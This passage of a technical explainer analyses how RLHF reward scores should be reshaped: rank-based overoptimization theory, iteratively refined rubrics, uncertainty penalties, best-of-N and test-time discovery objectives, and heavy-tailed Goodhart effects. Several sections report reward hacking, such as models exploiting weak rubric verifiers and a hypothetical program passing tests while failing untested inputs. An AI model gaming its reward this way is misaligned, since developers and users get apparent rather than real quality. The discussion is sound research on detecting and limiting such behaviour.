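Zhang and colleagues treat the proxy score as a distorted function of true quality, S = f(V). Their theorem puts both on a scale of ranks, so that the starting model's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 in quality and also in score. The distortion f can then only change the order of the responses. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β reaches a KL divergence that does not depend on f, and an average true quality of

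E[V] = ∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1.

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response scoring u, so f⁻¹ is the expected-quality curve G. The exponential weight appears because ideal training multiplies the probability of a response scoring u by e^(u/β). The trained model therefore produces mostly top-scoring responses, and its quality depends on how good those are. At β = 0.1, 63 percent of its responses come from the top tenth of scores and only 0.7 percent from the bottom half.

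The formula gives these average qualities for a proxy that ranks responses correctly and for two that reverse the order of half of them:

| Proxy's ranking | β = 0.25 (KL 0.48) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top half reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Reversing the ranking of the bottom half of responses does almost no harm, but reversing the top half gives the highest scores to responses of middling quality, and training concentrates on them as β falls. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks only the top 10 percent correctly soon comes close to the best possible win rate as the KL divergence grows.

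To be "correct at the top," a proxy must keep poor responses out of the top ranks. If it reverses the order within the top 10 percent but places no other responses there, average quality still tends to 0.9 as β shrinks. Average quality falls severely only if the proxy ranks low-quality responses near the top.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying training in a simplified setting. Responses that score below the model's current average generally do not gain probability, so wrong scores in that range are mostly harmless unless they belong to the best responses.

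### Rubrics that separate excellent from great

A reward model needs examples of excellent responses to learn to rank them, but the starting model rarely produces any. A stronger language model can supply them, but the reward model may then learn the stronger model's style instead of what makes its answers good. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of responses from the starting model and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. On health questions, training with the first reward model gave a win rate of 26.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for the second.

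A rubric limits the reward to stated criteria. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a language model checks whether the response meets it. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then receives two responses and adds, splits or rewrites criteria so that the rubric distinguishes between those responses. In the iterative version, the current rubric scores a pool of responses, and the two with the highest scores become the next pair. Each round therefore refines how the rubric separates the responses it currently scores highest.

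One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses diagnosed a clot in the cavernous sinus, a vein behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also included a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response mentioned. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger finished version of the same model. "Good" response pairs came from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from a pool of 16 leading models. HealthBench is a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The last two columns show how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better response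 in pairs from Qwen3-8B (high end) and from the starting model (low end).

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy, high end | Accuracy, low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
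| 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better pairs mostly improved accuracy at the high end, and the trained models improved with it. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubric or on a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with four diverse pairs declined much later.

The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so accuracy below 50 percent does not mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which gives the reward a slope where it was flat. The win rates also favour the method somewhat, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the response pairs. The HealthBench scores also rose, and they are better evidence of real improvement.

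A model can still overoptimize a rubric reward at high scores. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade its responses on a separate benchmark. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72 percent. A rubric score cannot exceed 1, so this is another case where a bounded reward did not prevent overoptimization. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single shortcut earned credit every time.

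A better verifier solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three leading models to check the criteria that a verifier newly credited. With a weak verifier on medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Even with the strong verifier, judges who saw no rubric preferred the starting model's responses. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content.

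Rubrics also become less able to distinguish between responses as the model improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all responses in a GRPO group get the same score, leaving no training signal, it is almost always because they all meet every criterion. *RuACT* (2026) adds finer criteria beneath one that every response meets and splits the original weight among them. The reward for the general requirement stays limited, but the model can still learn from differences in how well responses meet it.

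### The case against flattening

If the best responses determine how good the trained model is, a concave utility weakens the signal where it matters most. The rank model shows what is at stake. Suppose a developer rewards all responses in the top half equally, which gives an average quality of 0.75 at a KL divergence of 0.69. Training on the raw score at the same divergence does better or worse depending on how well the proxy ranks the top half:

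| Proxy's ranking within the top half | Raw score | Equal reward for the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Flattening discards real improvement in the first row and prevents harm in the last. The theorem therefore supports having accurate scores at the high end, but not giving full weight to inaccurate ones.

A concave function can also keep the responses in order without making their rewards equal. It gives less weight to differences that the reward model cannot reliably measure. If each extra point of score in the top half predicts a fifth of a point of quality, the utility should have a slope of one fifth there. The theorem does not contradict this, because its distortions change the order of responses but not the spread of scores, and a concave function changes only the spread.

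A concave utility could also slow training, even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can attract so much probability early in training that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time, if the best response is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre response a low reward avoids this delay, but a concave utility raises its reward relative to the best response's. With scores of 0, 4 and 9, taking square roots raises the middle response's reward from 44 to 67 percent of the top reward.

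To choose between repairing, flattening and trusting the top scores, a developer should measure how accurately the reward model ranks top responses. The expected accuracy depends on the gap between scores. For a 2-point gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time. If they do so for pairs near the top, the scores there should get full weight on the Bradley-Terry scale. If they prefer it only 60 percent of the time, the 2-point lead is equivalent to about 0.4 points, so the utility's slope should be about 0.2. At 50 percent the utility should be flat, and below 50 percent the reward model needs repair.

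Ranking accuracy predicts the results of training imperfectly. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as true quality. They compared ordinary accuracy with versions that ignore errors on responses that training is unlikely to make more probable. These versions usually predicted the gain in quality better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer would also have to repeat the measurement as training changes the model's responses.

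### Discounting by uncertainty

Unlike a concave function, which marks down every high score, an uncertainty penalty marks down only the doubtful ones. It requires a range of plausible rewards for each response, which can be estimated, for example, by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single effective reward from such a range. In the pessimistic reading, an adversary may replace the believed distribution of the reward r with a worse one, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The adversary's best choice leaves an effective reward of

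−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

In the Bayesian reading, exp(r/β) stands for the probability that a response is optimal, and averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives

β log E[exp(r/β)].

If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², it lowers the pessimistic reward to μ − σ²/(2β) and raises the Bayesian reward to μ + σ²/(2β).

With β = 1, two responses that both have a mean score of 8 but have variances of 0.5 and 6.4 get pessimistic rewards of 7.75 and 4.8. A fixed function of the mean score would give both the same reward.

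The penalty can nevertheless produce a concave curve. Suppose that β is 1 and the variance is 0.1 times the square of the mean score, because the reward models disagree more about responses with high scores:

| Mean score | Variance | Pessimistic reward | Bayesian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
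| 12 | 14.4 | 4.8 | 19.2 |

Raising the score from 2 to 4 adds 1.4 to the pessimistic reward, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.2. Beyond 10 the reward falls, which could not happen with an increasing utility. The curve bends this way only if variance grows faster than linearly with the score. If the variance were half the score, the pessimistic reward would be 0.75 times the score, a constant discount. If the variance were the same for every response, the optimum would not change.

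If a developer only wants the highest average quality minus the KL penalty, the right utility is the mean, with neither variance term, provided that the mean already allows for error as G does. The average score of several reward models usually doesn't, because all of them may score too high. The pessimistic penalty guards against this, and the developer can choose its strength. Hahami and colleagues set it by the same β as the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two play different roles and need not match. At β = 0.1, a variance of 1 lowers the reward by 5 points.

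The method depends on variance estimates that are often poor. With five reward models, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71 percent. The Gaussian formula can also be badly wrong when the reward models' scores are split. If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 8 and two give it 0, then at β = 0.5 the formula gives about −5, lower than any of the ten scores, while the exact pessimistic reward is 0.8.

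*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating reward uncertainty. Two train several scorers, and two vary or infer the weights of a single scorer. None was consistently best, and the paper attributes the smaller gains from larger models to overconfidence. It does not test whether the estimates improve language model training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward hacking incidents with a related discount, but its experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots. It also assumes that larger errors come with greater uncertainty.

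This assumption fails when the reward models share a mistake. If they were all trained on labels from annotators who favour a confident tone, they will all give similarly high scores to a confident wrong answer, and the penalty will be close to zero. A concave utility would still reduce the reward for that answer's last few points, but it would also do this to a correct answer with the same score.

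## Rare large successes: when high scores deserve full weight or more

Every reason so far for discounting a high score assumes that part of the score is error or that quality has a ceiling. Neither holds for a stock-trading agent whose reward is its actual profit, the example behind the warning that Kwa and colleagues give against bounded rewards. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme days can decide the total. Suppose a developer clips each day's profit to between −1 and 1:

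| Strategy | Daily results | Average profit | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Loses 1 on 99% of days, gains 300 on 1% | 2.01 | −0.98 |
| Steady | Gains 0.5 every day | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hidden risk | Gains 1 on 99.9% of days, loses 5,000 on 0.1% | −4.00 | 0.998 |

Clipping reverses the order of the three strategies. The reward was right before the developer changed it, so clipping introduced the misspecification. An owner who dislikes risk might still prefer the steady strategy to the long shot, but that preference belongs in the definition of quality. Risk aversion would also make a loss of 5,000 count for more, while clipping makes it count the same as a loss of 1.

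### A curve that bends upward

High scores can deserve more weight than low ones even when the score contains error. Suppose quality V has a Laplace distribution with scale 1, so its density is proportional to exp(−|v|), and the error X is independent and Gaussian with variance 1. For positive v, the density of quality given a score s is proportional to

exp(−v) × exp(−(s − v)²/2).

Completing the square turns this into a normal curve with mean s − 1. At high scores almost all plausible qualities are positive, so G(s) is close to s − 1. Including negative qualities gives the exact curve,

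G(s) = s − (2q − 1),

where q is the chance that a response scoring s has positive quality.

| Score | Expected quality | Slope of G | Expected quality if the two distributions trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slope rises because large errors become rare faster than large qualities do. Each extra unit of quality is about 2.7 times as rare as the one before. An error of 1 is only 1.6 times as rare as an error of 0, but an error of 4 is 33 times as rare as an error of 3. Beyond an error of about 1, each further point is therefore more likely to come from higher quality than from a larger error. A score of 6 is about 7 times as likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 1 as from a quality of 3 and an error of 3.

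The right utility here is convex for positive scores. A cap at 3 would give a response with expected quality 5 the same reward as one with expected quality 2.

In the last column of the table, quality is Gaussian and error is Laplace. Expected quality now levels off at 1, so a cap is right. But the scores have the same distribution as before, since they are still the sum of a Gaussian and a Laplace variable, so a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

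### Training a model for best-of-N

Reshaping the score does not change which response best-of-N picks from a given set. But developers often train a model and then use best-of-N when it answers, and the training reward can account for this. Suppose one model always scores 5, while another scores 9 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise. The second has a lower average, 4.5, but the best of four of its responses averages 7.1 because the selection usually discards the poor ones.

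In *InfAlign* (2024), Balashankar, Sun and colleagues work out which reward suits this kind of deployment. Their objective is the chance that the trained model's best of N beats the starting model's best of N, minus a KL penalty. They prove that ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward gives the best model. Let u be a response's quantile among the starting model's responses, and F(u) the share of the trained model's responses below that quantile. The slope of the right transformation is then

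N² u^(N−1) F(u)^(N−1).

A small improvement at quantile u matters only if the model's other N − 1 responses rank lower and the starting model's best response lies right at u. The first condition has probability F(u)^(N−1), and the second has density N u^(N−1). The remaining factor of N in the slope counts the responses that could be the winner. Since F(u) increases with u, the slope does too, so the transformation is convex. Early in training, F(u) is close to u, so for N = 4 the slope is about 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile. The exact transformation has to be calculated iteratively because F depends on it, but Balashankar and colleagues find that exp(10u) works almost as well for N = 4.

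This transformation is convex in the quantile but not in the raw score. If scores are normally distributed, exp(10u) reaches 20 percent of its maximum at one standard deviation above the average, 80 percent at two and 99 percent at three. As a function of raw score, it is steepest near the 92nd percentile and almost flat beyond the 99.9th. Best-of-N deployment therefore justifies discounting gains only from a higher score, but with this objective it does not justify unlimited credit for extreme scores.

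High scores are flattened because the objective counts wins. If the developer instead wants the highest average quality from best-of-N sampling, and the score measures quality exactly, each point of score should have a weight of N F^(N−1), where F is the share of the trained model's responses with lower scores. For N = 4, a point counts for 0.5 at the median, 2.9 at the 90th percentile and 4 at the top.

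Balashankar and colleagues tested the method by training Google's PaLM 2 models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated each quantile from 100 of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. With exp(10u), the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3 percent higher than the best earlier method's on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the results and agreed with human preferences only about 77 percent of the time, so gains of a few percent are modest evidence that people would notice an improvement.

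The same theory gives a concave transformation when an attacker seeking harmful output draws N responses from a model and keeps the worst. The transformation's slope is then N²(1 − u)^(N−1)(1 − F(u))^(N−1), which is largest for the worst responses. Training with −exp(−10u) improved the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 percent. A developer might therefore want a convex reward for helpfulness and a concave one for safety in the same model.

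Later methods directly reward the best response in a group. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant gains on maths and competitive programming from training for the selection procedure used at deployment. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) optimises the highest reward among k responses on coding tasks, and finds that a continuous reward is crucial. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) describes a version that credits each response with the amount it raises the group's maximum. If four responses score 2, 5, 6 and 9, the best gets a credit of 3 and the others get none. Raising the 9 to 12 increases its credit from 3 to 6, so extra points at the top count in full.

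With right-or-wrong rewards, this credit is zero whenever two responses are correct. Mahajan and colleagues therefore give one correct response its reward minus the group average. They also train five variants of a model together, each contributing one response. On Sudoku, the chance that at least one of five responses was correct rose from 74.2 to 80.3 percent. For 44 percent of the puzzles, exactly one variant found the solution. The gain comes from using several variants, so it does not show how to weight high scores.

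All of these methods assume that the highest-scoring response should be chosen. If the scorer is imperfect, best-of-N can pick worse responses as N grows, and training a model for best-of-N would then produce more responses that the scorer overrates.

### Searching for one record

In scientific search, a single excellent solution can make up for thousands of failures. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a language model on one problem while it is trying to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises

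log E[exp(tR)],

where R is the reward and t controls the emphasis on the highest rewards. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains, this quantity divided by t approaches the average reward when t is near zero and the maximum reward when t is very large. For a single starting point, the logarithm does not change which model is best, so the method in effect uses the convex utility exp(tR).

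Each attempt gets a weight of exp(tR) divided by the average of exp(tR), and training makes attempts with weights above 1 more likely. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and t is 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.06, 0.47 and 3.46. The attempt with a reward of 2 is above the average of 1.5, but training makes it less likely.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a fixed t worked poorly, because large values made early training unstable and small ones gave almost no signal once improvements became small. They instead choose t for each group of 64 attempts so that the KL divergence from equal weights is log 2, which makes the weights about as concentrated as if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally. This makes the reward's units irrelevant, and a gain of a few microseconds late in training can count as much as a gain of a thousand microseconds at the start. The rule also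 limits outliers. An attempt far ahead of 63 equal ones gets about 31 percent of the total weight, however large its lead.

The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, made 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, at a cost of about $500 per problem. Many attempts started from earlier solutions, chosen by a rule that favours promising ones but also selects neglected ones.

| Task | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover | How a program checks it |
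|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | Calculates the bound that a construction proves |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | Calculates the bound that a construction proves |
| Matrix operation on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs | Tests correctness and measures runtime |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 | Scores the program on test cases |
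| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | Compares the output with held-out counts |

TTT-Discover did not set a record on every task. It did worse than an earlier AI system on a second autocorrelation inequality, and it did not clearly beat the best human entry in another chip-programming contest. A search method that does not train the model reached 0.70 on the single-cell data.

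To see how much the objective mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the matrix task with other settings. The best runtime was 1,203 microseconds with the full method, 1,484 with a fixed t, 1,986 when training maximised the average reward, and 2,061 without training. But when every attempt had to start from scratch, the objective made almost no difference, with runtimes of 5,274 and 5,329 microseconds. They report one best result for each setting and say that more tuning might help the alternatives. *CURIO* (2026), which describes the same objective, warns that emphasising the top with a large t can reduce exploration of promising ideas that score poorly now.

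The case for full weight is strongest for the two mathematical problems. A construction that proves a better bound is a better result, and anyone can verify it by calculation. The other scores are just as precise but leave out part of the goal. The chip contest's organisers noted that the winning program stores intermediate values at low precision. The contest rules allow this, but it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. Eric Sun, who reviewed the single-cell result, cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

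Such an omission is an error X even if the checker returns the same number every time. If a program were fast only because it failed on inputs the tests left out, its measured runtime would be exact but its true quality would be close to zero. An objective that favours the highest reward would focus much of the training on that program. Developers should therefore check what a solution could sacrifice without lowering its score before they give extra weight to the top scores.

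### When quality and error are both heavy-tailed

If both quality and error can be enormous, either could produce an extreme score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the case where quality and error follow independent power laws. They find that as selection becomes stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses approaches 1 if quality has the heavier tail, but becomes negative if error does.

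Suppose a score is the sum of quality V and an independent error X, with P(V > t) = 1/t² and P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t of at least 1. When a score is very large, usually only one of the two terms is large. At a score of 100, the large term is quality about 98.5 percent of the time, and expected quality is 97. If the two distributions are swapped, expected quality is only 3 at a score of 100 and still about 3 at a score of 1,000. High scores therefore deserve full weight in the first case and a cap in the second, even though the scores have the same distribution in both.

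If quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, then by symmetry the expected quality at score s, G(s), is s/2. A response scoring 100 has an expected quality of 50, although with heavy tails its actual quality is probably close to 0 or 100. Each extra point raises expected quality by half a point, even at high scores, so only a constant discount is justified, however heavy the tails.

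When error is not independent of quality, their tails alone do not determine whether high scores deserve full weight. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails for the worst responses. Selecting for higher scores then makes average quality fall without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example with light-tailed quality in which large errors mostly occur in poor responses. The average quality of responses scoring above a threshold m falls towards zero as 1/m² if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and as 1/m³ if it falls as 1/x⁴. Quality therefore falls faster when the error tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. The paper does not analyse dependent errors when quality is also heavy-tailed.

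Researchers disagree about whether reward model error or true quality has the heavier tail in practice. A reward model that is as capable as the language model, and that keeps learning from new labels, might make errors that are small compared with real differences in quality. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that systems that change their surroundings can create heavy-tailed errors through feedback. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Measured and true performance had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

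They also consider scores that are not themselves heavy-tailed. If the score has an upper limit, an enormous error can only come from enormous harm that the score missed. The important comparison may then be between the largest possible benefits and the largest possible harms, though they call this argument speculative.

In the power-law example, carefully judging ten responses that score 100 would almost certainly distinguish the two cases, because nearly all such responses are excellent in one case and nearly all are ordinary in the other.
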